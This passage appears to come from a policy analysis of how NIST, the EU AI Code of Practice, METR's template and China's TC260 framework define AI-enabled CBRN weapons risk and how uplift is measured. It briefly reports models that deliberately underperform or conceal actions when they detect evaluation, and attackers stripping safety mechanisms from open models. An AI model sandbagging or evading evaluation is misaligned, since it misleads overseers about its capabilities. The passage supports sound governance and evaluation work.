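The CBRN tags also omit a concern from section 2.1, where NIST rightly recommends monitoring whether AI systems are connected to relevant data and tools. One such connection is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer. The Profile suggests reassessing a model's risks after someone adds this, but that action has no CBRN tag. Anyone who filtered the tables for CBRN would check what the model had learned in training but could overlook the documents it can search. NIST's suggestion to consider releasing a model in stages also has no CBRN tag.

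### Threat profiles, baselines and thresholds in AI 800-1

In the same month as the final Profile, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) for developers of the most capable models. It is also voluntary guidance. It uses the executive order's definition nearly word for word, so it starts from lowering barriers for non-experts, while the Profile starts from access to information. The second draft (U.S. AI Safety Institute, 2025) followed in January 2025 with a long appendix on chemical and biological misuse.

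In both drafts, the developer begins by writing "threat profiles", which describe who might misuse the model and what they would be trying to do. The second draft adds the chain of tasks that leads to the harm and the part the model could play in each task. One profile might describe a lone attacker with little expertise and a known chemical agent, and another an organised group with some money and possible access to a laboratory. Threat profiles address a weakness of the Profile's definition, which leaves out the attacker. They also cover more than the non-experts in the executive order, because the appendix lists people with a PhD or equivalent experience as a separate type of attacker.

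The developer then estimates, for each profile, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The first draft compared the model with "alternative resources that are available to that actor", such as other AI models and digital tools. The second draft limits its scope to the additional or novel risk that a model introduces, "i.e., the marginal risk". The appendix calls this the "counterfactual effect" and notes that it varies between attackers. A professional who can already make a known pathogen in a well-equipped laboratory gains little from a chatbot's help with that task.

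Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises a lone novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, and a trained scientist's from 10% to 12%. Both drafts also suggest estimating how many people might try. If 1,000 novices and 10 scientists did, the model would add an expected 4 successful attacks by novices and 0.2 by scientists. The developer would then multiply each figure by the harm a typical attack of that kind would do, so the scientists could still account for more of the added harm if their weapons were far more deadly.

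In its first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to identify the level of misuse risk they consider unacceptable, with a separate threshold for each threat profile. Developers were to weigh the model's benefits and consider how far it makes the malicious task cheaper, opens it to more people, or lets them do it on a larger scale. The draft left the number to the developer and didn't specify what kind of number to use, such as an absolute or a relative increase in risk. With the figures above, a limit of one extra percentage point would allow the model based on the novice's increase (0.4 points) but block it based on the scientist's (2 points). A limit of double the original chance would do the reverse, since the novice's chance rises fivefold and the scientist's by only a fifth.

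The second draft drops the separate thresholds. Instead, developers match the model's expected capabilities to suitable safeguards and consider the risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances". Other wording is milder too. The 2024 draft advised developers with inadequate safeguards to consider modifying, delaying or cancelling a release, and the 2025 draft omits cancelling. The first draft's list of safeguards included not developing a dangerous model at all, but the corresponding entry in the second only mentions delaying it. The second draft does still advise developers to halt work if they can't protect a model from theft and its safety depends on keeping it secret.

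The second draft is much more precise than the first about how to measure uplift, but less definite about what a developer should do when it finds some. A company could follow the second draft carefully, discover that its model considerably helps novices, and release the model anyway because its own tolerance for risk was high, as long as it documented why it thought the risk acceptable.

### How the second draft would measure uplift

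The appendix sorts barriers into three kinds. Technical barriers are scientific difficulties, including tacit knowledge. Operational barriers include the need for facilities, money and time, as well as suppliers' checks on customers. Motivational barriers, which have no equivalent in the Profile, may stop someone from starting because the work looks impossibly hard or would require recruiting collaborators. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that a model could weaken both obstacles by making a complex process look manageable and reducing the need for other people. A test based on dangerous facts would miss this effect because a model can encourage someone without providing any such facts.

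It describes four ways of testing a model:

- sets of questions with known answers, which a computer can mark;
- longer tasks in which the model has to give usable guidance;
- experts who question the model and judge its replies;
- uplift studies.

The institute considers uplift studies generally more reliable than expert judgement as evidence of real-world capability, because they measure what people achieve. Participants may do computer work, plan an entire attack without carrying it out, or do practical work in a laboratory. Laboratory studies are the most informative and the most expensive. For safety, the institute expects them to use harmless substitutes that require similar skills.

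Some of its advice on these studies affects what counts as uplift. A study should have enough participants to rule out an effect large enough to worry about, so a small trial that finds no significant difference isn't reassuring. Analysts should look especially closely at the best performers, since a few people who gain a great deal may be a serious risk even if the average gain is modest. They should also record changes in speed, confidence and motivation, which aren't captured by p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>, the difference in the chance of success.

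Question sets are still useful as a quick first check. If a model fails questions much easier than the real task, it probably can't help much with the real task. But the institute noted in January 2025 that the best models often already matched human experts on such simpler tests, so fewer and fewer models would fail. Testers also have to give a model the tools a user might give it, or they may underestimate what it can do. The institute reports that in joint pilot studies with its British counterpart, models did better on DNA and protein sequence tasks once they could run code and use biology software.

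NIST offers a shortcut for developers who can't afford laboratory trials. If a new model does clearly worse on laboratory troubleshooting questions than a model that has been through such a trial, the developer might conclude that the new model's risk is manageable. This conclusion depends on how well performance on those questions predicts how much a model helps people in practice, and NIST advises developers to check that where they can.

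The appendix also ranks abilities by how much harm they could do relative to their legitimate uses. Combining information from many sources, which is close to the Profile's meaning of "synthesis", is in the lowest of three groups because scientists need it constantly. Laboratory assistance is in the middle group, and help with turning an agent into a weapon or evading security checks is in the top one. The institute suggests basic identity checks and monitoring for the lowest group, and adds proof that the user belongs to a recognised institution for the middle group. Although information can also belong in the top group if its main use is harmful, the ranking treats a model that helps with laboratory work as more dangerous than one that summarises the literature. This order can't be derived from the Profile's definition.

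Three of the Profile's actions deal with filtering dangerous material out of the training data, but here filtering is one of several safeguards. The institute points out that a model trained on filtered data may still do well at a dangerous task because of what it has learned from related areas of biology.

AI 800-1 covers less than the Profile in two respects. It addresses large general-purpose models but not smaller specialised ones, so it excludes the biological design tools that worried NIST. It also has one appendix on chemical and biological misuse and another on cyberattacks, but none on radiological or nuclear weapons.

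### Where the guidance stands

NIST (2025) released the second draft of AI 800-1 on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump took office and revoked the executive order that had called for it. After the revocation, NIST's page for the draft, updated on 4 February, still invited comments until 15 March. The thresholds and baselines in AI 800-1 have only the authority of a draft, whereas the Profile is a finished publication. NIST planned to revise the Profile as evidence accumulated, but the July 2024 version was still the one listed in December 2025.

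In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department said CAISI would evaluate AI systems for national security risks and focus on "demonstrable" ones, such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A demonstrable risk requires some evidence that a model makes a difference, which is closer to the approach in AI 800-1 than to the Profile's. The examples again omitted radiological and nuclear weapons.

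## How does the EU Code of Practice define the danger, and what must a signatory show?

The EU's Code defines the danger by what a model helps to bring about, and the definition does not mention information. It comes first in Appendix 1.4 of the Safety and Security chapter, which lists four "specified systemic risks". The other three are loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full wording online.

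The first sentence covers risks from enabling CBRN "attacks or accidents". The second adds that this includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" (the barriers clause) or "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved" (the impact clause). Both clauses apply to a range of activities, from designing a weapon to using it.

### What the wording covers

The definition covers attacks and accidents, so a dangerous answer doesn't meet it by itself. A signatory must consider what someone could do with the answer. A hazardous textbook passage that a model recites matters only if it brings an attacker appreciably closer to an attack, makes an attack worse, or contributes to an accident.

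The word "accidents" extends the Code's definition to people who intend no harm. For example, a legitimate laboratory might follow a model's bad advice on containment, and a pathogen might escape. NIST's definition fits that case badly because it is about "nefarious" information. The usual calculation of uplift also fits badly, because the laboratory wasn't attempting a harmful task and so there is no chance of success to compare. A signatory could still compare the chance of an accident with and without the model, but the Code gives no example of such a test.

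The barriers clause is the part closest to the American executive order of 2023, which referred to "non-experts". The EU clause refers to "malicious actors" instead, so it has no upper limit on skill. The word "entry" does suggest newcomers rather than a state that already has a working weapons programme, but a trained chemist who wanted a biological weapon would also be a newcomer.

The impact clause extends the definition to people who face few barriers. It would cover the design tool in the earlier example, which made an expert group's weapon ten times as deadly without making the group more likely to succeed.

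The Code lists more activities than NIST does: design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use of "related weapons or materials". The robotic laboratory that worried the Johns Hopkins center fits easily, because its operator can get past the skill barrier without learning anything from the machine. "Materials" covers dangerous substances not yet made into weapons. It would be unreasonable to read the "and" in the list as requiring a model to help with all six activities, because signatories are to interpret the text in light of its objective of assessing and reducing systemic risk, according to one of the chapter's recitals (the explanatory passages before the commitments).

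The definition introduces its two clauses with "includes", and the chapter's glossary says that "including", in any grammatical form, introduces a minimum and not a complete list. A signatory must therefore consider at least those two clauses. A model that lowered the barriers only slightly, but for hundreds of millions of users, might enable attacks without triggering the barriers clause, and the Code lists the number of users among the possible sources of risk.

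The glossary defines "appropriate" and "state of the art" but not "significantly". The drafters set no number, don't say whether to measure by difference or by ratio, and name no baseline. But where Appendix 1 is in doubt, signatories should interpret it in light of the AI Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. A small change in the odds of starting a pandemic could then be more significant than a large change in the odds of a minor poisoning. Signatories should also bear in mind that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Help that any library or older chatbot can give is hardly specific to those capabilities, so this definition favours counting only marginal risk.

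### From recital 110 to the final text

The idea of barriers comes from the AI Act itself. *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that "international approaches", which it doesn't name, have identified a need to pay attention to CBRN risks, "such as the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered".

The recital also refers to lower barriers for "weapons development, design acquisition, or use", where a comma is probably missing after "design". The Code's drafters treated design and acquisition as separate activities in every version. Read literally, "design acquisition" would mean getting hold of a design, which is access to information.

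The first draft of the code, in November 2024, referred to dual-use science that enables weapons attacks and did not mention barriers. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* added the barriers clause in December 2024, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* added the impact clause in March 2025.

| Version | Harm | Barriers to entry | Impact | Activities |
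|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recital 110 of the AI Act | CBRN risks in general | Lowered | Not mentioned | Development, design, acquisition, use |
| First draft | Weapons attacks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The same four |
| Second draft | Weapons attacks | Significantly lowered, as an example | Not mentioned | The same four |
| Third draft | Attacks or accidents | Significantly lowered | Increased | The same four |
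| Final Code | Attacks or accidents | Significantly lowered | Significantly increased | Release and distribution added, and materials as well as weapons |

The EU drafters started with a vague phrase about science and ended with a definition that covers lower barriers, greater impact and accidents. NIST did the opposite with barriers, deleting them from its definition and keeping easier access. After the second draft, the EU drafters narrowed their definition only once, by adding "significantly" to the impact clause. Without that word, any increase in the possible harm would have counted.

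CDT (2024), a digital rights group, objected that the first draft concentrated on severe risks, such as CBRN, whose likelihood, or even definition, was unclear for lack of evidence. It wanted the drafters to prioritize more immediate and better-evidenced risks to fundamental rights. Instead, they dropped large-scale illegal discrimination, one of the main risks in the second draft, from the main list in the third. They explained that other laws and other parts of the AI Act dealt better with some of the risks they had considered. CDT's concern about the evidence was reasonable at the time. The Code addresses it by requiring each signatory to gather evidence on its own model, which only works if that evidence bears on the risk as defined.

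The drafters also changed how they protected legitimate science. In the second draft, they noted that the CBRN entry was without prejudice to legitimate research and beneficial applications, and that capabilities "are not risks in themselves", since many are useful. The final entry has no such note. In a recital on innovation, the drafters instead encourage methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledge that such precise methods take more technical effort than cruder ones.

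This protection is weaker than it looks, because "unduly" allows some loss and none of the chapter's measures requires a signatory to test how much useful biology its safeguards block. A company could satisfy the CBRN commitments with a model that refused every question about viruses and was therefore useless to a vaccine laboratory.

### What a signatory has to do

Under Measure 2.1, a signatory searches for systemic risks by considering possible harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. It then adds the four specified risks, which include CBRN, regardless of what it found. A company can conclude that its model poses little CBRN risk only after analysing that risk.

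The analysis begins with scenarios of how the risk might become real (Measure 2.2). A signatory might imagine a lone beginner with a public chatbot, or a small group of trained biologists with money and a laboratory. These scenarios resemble the threat profiles in AI 800-1 and make the phrase "malicious actors" more specific. The Code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios in "appropriate" detail, and the signatory decides what is appropriate.

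It then gathers "model-independent information" (Measure 3.1), evidence not tied to the particular model. Possible methods include web searches, literature reviews, records of past incidents, interviews with experts, and studies of what other models on the market can do. This work could supply most of what a signatory needs for a baseline, because it shows what an attacker can already find and do. But no measure calls for an estimate of p<sub>0</sub>, the attacker's chance of success without the model. The methods also include reviewing training data, but the Code's example is a search for signs of tampering, not for CBRN information as in the Profile.

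Measure 3.2 requires evaluations of the model. The drafters list the following as examples:

- question-and-answer sets, benchmarks and longer tasks;
- red-teaming and other adversarial testing;
- human uplift studies;
- simulations, and "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately give a bad trait in order to study it);
- substitute tests for classified material.

Human uplift studies are therefore optional, but signatories must do open-ended testing, which looks for abilities that nobody thought to put in a fixed test. Evaluations must also be rigorous, with large enough samples, reproducible results, and some assurance that the findings hold outside the test.

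Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. Testers may give the model more computing time, connect it to tools, refine their instructions or train it further. They must use at least state-of-the-art techniques, guard against the model deliberately underperforming, and at least match what the misuse actors in the scenarios could do. If a scenario involves a group able to retrain a model to remove its refusals, the testers must be able to do that too. They must also match the tools and software the model is likely to have in real use. A signatory planning to sell its model with document search would therefore have to test it with document search, which the Profile's CBRN actions do not cover.

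Strong elicitation guards against underestimating a model, but it doesn't show how much the model would help a novice. A skilled tester may obtain guidance that a novice wouldn't know how to ask for, or couldn't tell from a confidently stated mistake. The test result is closer to an upper limit on the help available than to an estimate of uplift for a particular person.

The Code requires evaluators to have relevant expertise, indicated, for example, by a PhD or three years' work in the field, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Independent outside evaluators must also take part, unless the signatory can't find qualified ones or shows that the model is at least as safe as an accepted "safe reference model". The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. That is reasonable for a question set or a red-teaming exercise, but recruiting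 volunteers and running a laboratory trial in that time would be hard.

After testing, the signatory models how the harm could come about (Measure 3.3) and estimates its probability and severity (Measure 3.4). As an invented example, suppose 100 groups a year attempt an attack, the AI model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, and a successful attack kills 500 people on average. The model would then add 0.2 expected attacks and 100 expected deaths a year. A signatory could report this calculation, but the Code also allows qualitative estimates, so it could instead rate the probability "unlikely" and the impact "high". Readers couldn't tell from those ratings whether anyone had compared the attackers' chances with and without the model.

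The signatory compares the result with measurable risk tiers it has defined by model capabilities, leaving a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. Under Measure 4.2, it may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the analysis, and where necessary restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. AI 800-1 let a developer document a high tolerance for risk and release the model anyway. A signatory also chooses its own criteria, but it must justify them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

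It does this in a Model Report, which it normally submits by the time the model goes on the market. Besides the justification, the report must contain:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, with an account of how testers scored and elicited the model;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited;
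- a comparison of the scores with "human baselines", where applicable.

A human baseline is how well people do on the same test as the model. If a model correctly answers 60% of a set of laboratory questions and virologists answer 40%, the model beats the human baseline. This comparison does not measure how well a person does with the model's help.

### Is it an uplift definition?

The Code defines the harm in terms closer to uplift than NIST's Profile does, because a signatory has to consider what people can do with the model. But "uplift" is too narrow a label for the EU definition. Only the barriers clause describes uplift in the strict sense of a better chance of completing a harmful task. The impact clause concerns how bad the result is, and the definition also covers accidents, which don't involve a harmful task.

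As evidence, Measure 3.2 requires evaluations of a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", where affordances are what the model's set-up allows it to do, such as using tools. Because of the "and/or", a signatory can test the model's capabilities without measuring its effect on a person.

The requirement for external validity doesn't close this gap. The glossary defines it as making test results a suitable proxy for "model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A question set could fully meet that standard if the model answered real users as well as it answered the test, yet still provide little evidence of whether those users would succeed in a laboratory.

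The Code could arguably be read more strictly. Evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. If uplift studies are the best available evidence, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute generally considered them to be, the AI Office could argue that a signatory with a highly capable model ought to run one or rely on a comparable study. The chapter's first recital partly supports this argument, because it states that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

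A question set can do that for a weak model that fails even the easy questions. The best models no longer fail them, so the recital's exception largely no longer applies to them.

However, the Code calls for methods that are "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk" and lists uplift studies as one example among several. It doesn't explicitly make these studies compulsory for CBRN, so the most likely reading is that a signatory must make a case about uplift but may build it from indirect evidence. The Code doesn't specify how strong that evidence has to be.

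### How METR turned the definition into a test

Developers had written their own rules on weapons risk before the final Code came out in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares company frameworks with Measure 2.1, using Anthropic's framework from May 2025 and OpenAI's from April 2025. Because those versions predate the final Code, they can't be restatements of its Appendix 1.4. Daws's *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026) reports that OpenAI later outlined how its safety work aligned with the Code.

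METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, translates the Code more directly. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the Code, though METR warns that it may not fully comply. The template copies the Code's CBRN entry almost word for word, then defines a capability level at which the developer must have particular safeguards in place.

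A model reaches that level if it can give "expert-level, interactive guidance that significantly increases the likelihood of success for non-experts" trying to develop, acquire or deploy a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people. This definition is based on uplift for novices. Unlike the Code, it gives a numerical threshold for deaths, but it doesn't define "significantly".

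METR measures it less directly, by comparing a model's scores on biological benchmarks with those of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. In 2025, the developers of these three models each decided, as a precaution, that their model might have reached a similar biological threshold. Under the template, a model with similar scores is presumed to have reached the level unless other evidence, such as a laboratory uplift study, indicates otherwise.

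This puts the burden of proof on the developer. It doesn't have to show that a model gives uplift before adding safeguards, and a laboratory study serves mainly to show that a high-scoring model is less dangerous than it looks. That fits the Code's precautionary principle, which is meant for risks that science can't yet fully assess. It also means that uplift is measured against the scores of three models whose developers had acted on the possibility of uplift. Because the benchmarks are biological, they could miss a model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology, even though the definition covers chemical weapons.

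The template leaves out radiological weapons because METR expects them to cause relatively few deaths, and nuclear weapons because METR thinks AI couldn't overcome the difficulty of obtaining nuclear materials. Both judgements may be right, but under the Code a signatory should reach them through an analysis that covers all four kinds of weapon. The Code's definition also includes accidents and the acquisition of materials, and it sets no minimum number of deaths.

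METR's template addresses the impact clause only in a bracketed suggestion that a developer could add a higher level for models that bring experts up to the standard of a leading state weapons programme. It notes that this second level becomes compulsory once a company decides that its model has reached the first, since the Code requires at least one level that the model has not reached. Models have improved so much since 2025 that practically every leading model would now reach the first level. The open question for their developers is how much the models help experts, and the template doesn't say how to measure that.

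The safeguards are fairly demanding. Before release, the developer would check the identity of anyone using advanced chemical or biological capabilities, monitor for misuse, filter harmful answers, and confirm that thousands of hours of red-teaming had found no universal way around them. It would not publish the model's weights, the numbers that would let anyone run a copy. In the November 2025 revision, METR kept the description of CBRN risk unchanged but added that it didn't believe the template was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels.

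### What has happened since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand access to the most advanced models, but its evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter had wanted an AI safety unit of 100.

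On 24 August, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. The lawyer Mätzler sees this as a sign of active enforcement in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By mid-October, the rules were facing a first test over incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Later that month, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk and provides a detailed checklist for dividing up those responsibilities.

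None of these steps amounts to published guidance on CBRN. Signatories still have to decide what "significantly" means and which tests are good enough. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and report biological risk. Their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, so the AI Office has trouble comparing results across companies. The problem also affects non-signatories, because the Code informs how the Commission judges companies that comply by other means.

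GovAI also finds that evaluations have concentrated on the standard public version of a model. They have less consistently covered trusted access programmes, which let vetted users do things the public version would refuse. Many users admitted for biological work are likely to be trained scientists, for whom the impact clause matters more than the barriers clause.

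## How does China's framework define the danger, and how has the wording changed?

TC260 defined the danger in 2024 as what untrained people could do with AI's help, but in 2025 as weapons knowledge spreading beyond anyone's control. Only the 2025 wording, from version 2.0 of the Framework, fits descriptions of the Chinese approach as a concern about access to information. TC260 replaced that version with version 3.0 in September 2026. Neither the release notice for version 3.0 nor the foreign ministry's comments on it quote an entry on weapons, so the older wording shows how Chinese thinking developed but may not match the current text.

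### Version 1.0 and the American executive order

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists weapons under "misuse of dual-use items and technologies". "Dual-use" is an export-control term for goods and know-how with both civilian and military uses. The framework's first example of such misuse is AI "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles.

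This closely follows President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered models "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" and listed the same four activities in the same order. Both texts also refer to serious risks to security, the economy and public health, and their next example is using automation to find and exploit software flaws across a wide range of targets. TC260's entry doesn't mention the order, but it is hard to believe that the drafters arrived at such similar wording independently.

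Version 1.0 of China's framework leaves out radiological weapons, which the US executive order on AI included, and adds missiles. It also uses "dual-use" to describe the items and technologies that people misuse, whereas the order used it to describe the model. This puts more weight on what someone does with AI and less on what a model could do in principle.

Like the order, the 2024 entry has most of the elements of an uplift test but lacks a baseline. TC260 published it two months after NIST removed the lowering of barriers from its own definition. For the following year, the Chinese text was closer to a capability uplift definition than the American Profile was.

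TC260 also included a separate entry on crime, which listed "teaching criminal techniques" among the ways AI could serve terrorism, violence, gambling and the drug trade. Teaching is a form of practical help, so this entry also covers more than access. Terrorism and weapons of mass destruction were in different entries, and TC260 didn't connect them until 2025.

Later readers have sometimes missed how different version 1.0 was. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on the 2025 release, says version 1.0 was concerned with malicious actors gaining access to knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons, but the 2024 entry doesn't mention knowledge. The commentary also attributes to version 1.0 a category of "derivative" social and environmental risks, which, according to SESEC, TC260 introduced only in version 2.0. Geopolitechs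 probably read the older text in light of the newer one.

### Version 2.0: knowledge out of control

In September 2025, TC260 renamed the risk 核生化导武器知识、能力失控, or "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The last word, 失控 (shīkòng), combines "lose" and "control".

AI researchers who write in English normally use "loss of control" to mean a machine escaping human direction, which the EU's Code lists as a separate risk from CBRN. TC260 also uses 失控 (loss of control) in this sense elsewhere in version 2.0, where it warns that an AI system might become self-aware and compete with humans for power. In the weapons entry, however, the term refers to losing control of knowledge, which can happen even when the model is working perfectly.

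Li Qiang, a military law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, examined the term 失控 ("loss of control") in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), written for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Li found no established Chinese definition of the term for AI and started from its everyday meaning. It can mean that something stops behaving according to the rules or human wishes, or that people lose the ability to manage it. Only the second meaning can apply to the weapons entry, because knowledge has no behavior.

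Li's definition covers AI systems that don't pursue the goals people intended, or that people can't effectively supervise. The glossary lists the weapons entry under the term Li defines, but the definition fits the entry badly. A chatbot that explains a toxin to a terrorist may be answering questions just as its developer intended, and the developer may be able to switch it off at any moment. The failure is that the answer has reached someone who shouldn't have it, and nobody can take it back.

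The full entry, which Li reproduces in Chinese and English, describes how this might happen:

1. Developers train AI on broad and varied material, which includes basic theory relevant to these weapons.
2. Retrieval-augmented generation adds to what the AI has learned.
3. If nobody manages this effectively, extremists and terrorists use it to obtain the knowledge, along with the ability to design, manufacture, synthesise and use the weapons.
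4. Existing control systems then fail, and threats to peace and security grow around the world.

This account begins with information access and ends with capability, but TC260 doesn't explain how one leads to the other. Of the five stages described earlier, it includes finding the facts and using the weapon but omits making a workable plan, getting materials and succeeding at the practical work. The 2025 entry also gives developers no way to tell how much help is too much, whereas version 1.0 counted the danger only if AI "greatly" reduced the requirements.

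TC260's 2024 entry refers to non-experts, while its 2025 entry names dangerous groups instead of a level of skill. The new wording covers experts whom the first definition left out, such as a trained chemist who joins an extremist group. It also makes it less clear whether the entry covers a disturbed individual. For example, a lone amateur with no ideology who wants revenge on a former employer fits the 2024 wording, but is neither an extremist nor a terrorist in the usual sense.

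TC260 also added "manufacture" to the list of activities and removed "acquire", which had covered obtaining a weapon by purchase or theft. Version 2.0 refers instead to terrorists acquiring knowledge. The 2024 entry would have more easily covered an AI system that helped someone find a corrupt supplier without teaching them any science.

TC260 also changed the harm it describes, from harm to national security, economic security and public health in version 1.0 to harm to global and regional peace and the failure of existing control systems in version 2.0. If governments restrict certain weapons knowledge to a small group of vetted people and a chatbot gives it to everyone, the control has failed before anyone carries out an attack, whether or not readers can use what they learn. The reference to control systems is the strongest reason to see version 2.0 as an access definition, even though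 it includes capabilities.

| | Executive order, October 2023 | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | A lower barrier of entry | Lower capability requirements | Knowledge and capabilities escape control |
| For whom | Non-experts | Non-experts | Extremists and terrorists |
| By how much | "Substantially" | "Greatly" | Not stated |
| Activities | Design, synthesise, acquire, use | The same four | Design, manufacture, synthesise, use |
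| Source of the help | Not stated | Not stated | Training data and retrieval |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Nuclear, biological, chemical, missiles | Nuclear, biological, chemical, missiles |

The English translation of the 2025 entry that Li reproduces reverses the condition under which the danger arises. It reads "without insufficient management", but the Chinese, 如不能有效管控, means "if it cannot be effectively controlled". The translation also describes retrieval as a way for terrorists to acquire the knowledge, whereas in the Chinese, retrieval supplements the training data.

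*Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a China Daily article, gives another English version, which describes terrorists acquiring know-how "and even" designing and making weapons. The word "even" makes weapon-making sound like a further and less likely step, much as researchers on uplift would put it, but the Chinese joins knowledge and capability with 以及, "as well as". Jiang's quotation also omits missiles from the list of weapons that terrorists might make.

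Sheehan and Singer describe the entry as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern AI systems inevitably take in dual-use knowledge during training. That seems right, since version 1.0 did not explain where the dangerous ability came from. They also quote Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who wrote that version 2.0 brought existential risks, including the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, "into policy considerations". Hong overstates the change on weapons, because TC260 had named them a year earlier, though without explaining how AI would spread the knowledge.

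In 2025, TC260 was also concerned about access outside the context of weapons. Sheehan and Singer report that it included an ethical risk in sensitive fields such as biology and genetics, where AI makes biological information more widely accessible.

### Missiles, but not radiological weapons

Unlike the Western list, versions 1.0 and 2.0 of TC260's framework name missiles and omit radiological weapons, though English-language commentators often call the Chinese entry "CBRN". The character 核, "nuclear", might cover stolen radioactive material, but a dirty bomb isn't normally considered a nuclear weapon, so neither version, read literally, would prompt a developer to consider one.

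Including missiles makes more sense in arms control, where officials treat weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems as a single problem. In 2004, China voted for UN Security Council resolution 1540, which requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "and their means of delivery" away from non-state actors. The resolution doesn't cover radiological weapons separately either.

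A reported incident in 2026 shows that the difference can matter. *高度警惕AI武器化风险* (2026) ("Be on high alert for the weaponisation of AI"), by a professor at Hangzhou City University, discusses media reports that a team of only a few people in the Middle East had used Anthropic's Claude to work on guided rockets, ballistic missiles and hypersonic gliders. The team reportedly used several AI agents to write code, look things up and check one another's work. The professor notes that the reports still need confirmation. If they are accurate, the team was working on the kind of weapon named in the Chinese lists. A missile with a conventional warhead falls outside the CBRN definitions in both the Profile and the Code.

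### What version 3.0 adds

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 says it updated the framework because AI has shifted from answering questions to carrying out tasks. Models can now plan over long periods, use tools and work across several applications. As they become more connected to the physical world, risks that used to stay online can spread into it. This shift is a reason to consider what AI enables people to do, because an agent can complete a step that its user doesn't understand.

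TC260 now also calls for research into shared rules for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI, and for timely action on risks to human survival and development. The principles in version 1.0 mentioned neither. The committee also wants to prevent deliberate misuse and keep AI under human control.

Version 3.0 applies both of the framework's earlier ways of thinking about danger to other risks. In a passage on data security, TC260 warns that knowledge and sensitive information from the training data are hidden in a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Attackers may be able to extract this material if safeguards are weak or if the model hasn't "forgotten" the sensitive parts. The harm here is a leak of data or personal information, but the reasoning is close to that of the 2025 weapons entry.

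TC260 describes the risk of cyberattacks, by contrast, in terms of capability. It calls the risk 网络攻击能力扩散, the spread of the ability to attack networks, and says AI has greatly lowered the technical threshold because an attacker can now give instructions in ordinary language. This resembles the 2024 wording on weapons, but it is not enough to conclude that TC260 has returned to that approach for weapons, since NIST also described cyber risk in terms of lowered barriers while defining CBRN risk mainly by access.

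Two other warnings would affect any test for weapons risk. TC260 reports that some models deliberately perform worse or conceal what they have done when they detect that they are being evaluated. A developer testing such a model might wrongly conclude that it had little knowledge of weapons. TC260 also points out that anyone with a copy of an open-source model may be able to remove its safety mechanisms, and that the developer can't send a fix to every copy.

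On 15 September 2026, the day after the release, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry how it assessed the risk that people could use AI to make biological weapons. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China takes the risks of AI very seriously and guards against misuse, and pointed to version 3.0 of the Framework, according to Yicai's report *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？外交部回应* (2026). He didn't estimate how likely such misuse was or how much AI might help. The ministry evidently regards the Framework as part of its answer to the question about weapons, but it is unclear from Guo's reply whether the ministry is concerned about access or uplift.

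The drafting history is another reason not to assume that the 2025 wording has survived. The national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting of version 2.0, according to Geopolitechs' translation of the official announcement. Xinhua's release notice for version 3.0 names other bodies and reports that TC260 updated the classification of risks. The new text covers application risks in section 2.2 and the measures against them in section 3.2, so a developer should check both before relying on a quotation from 2025.

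### Data, services and end use

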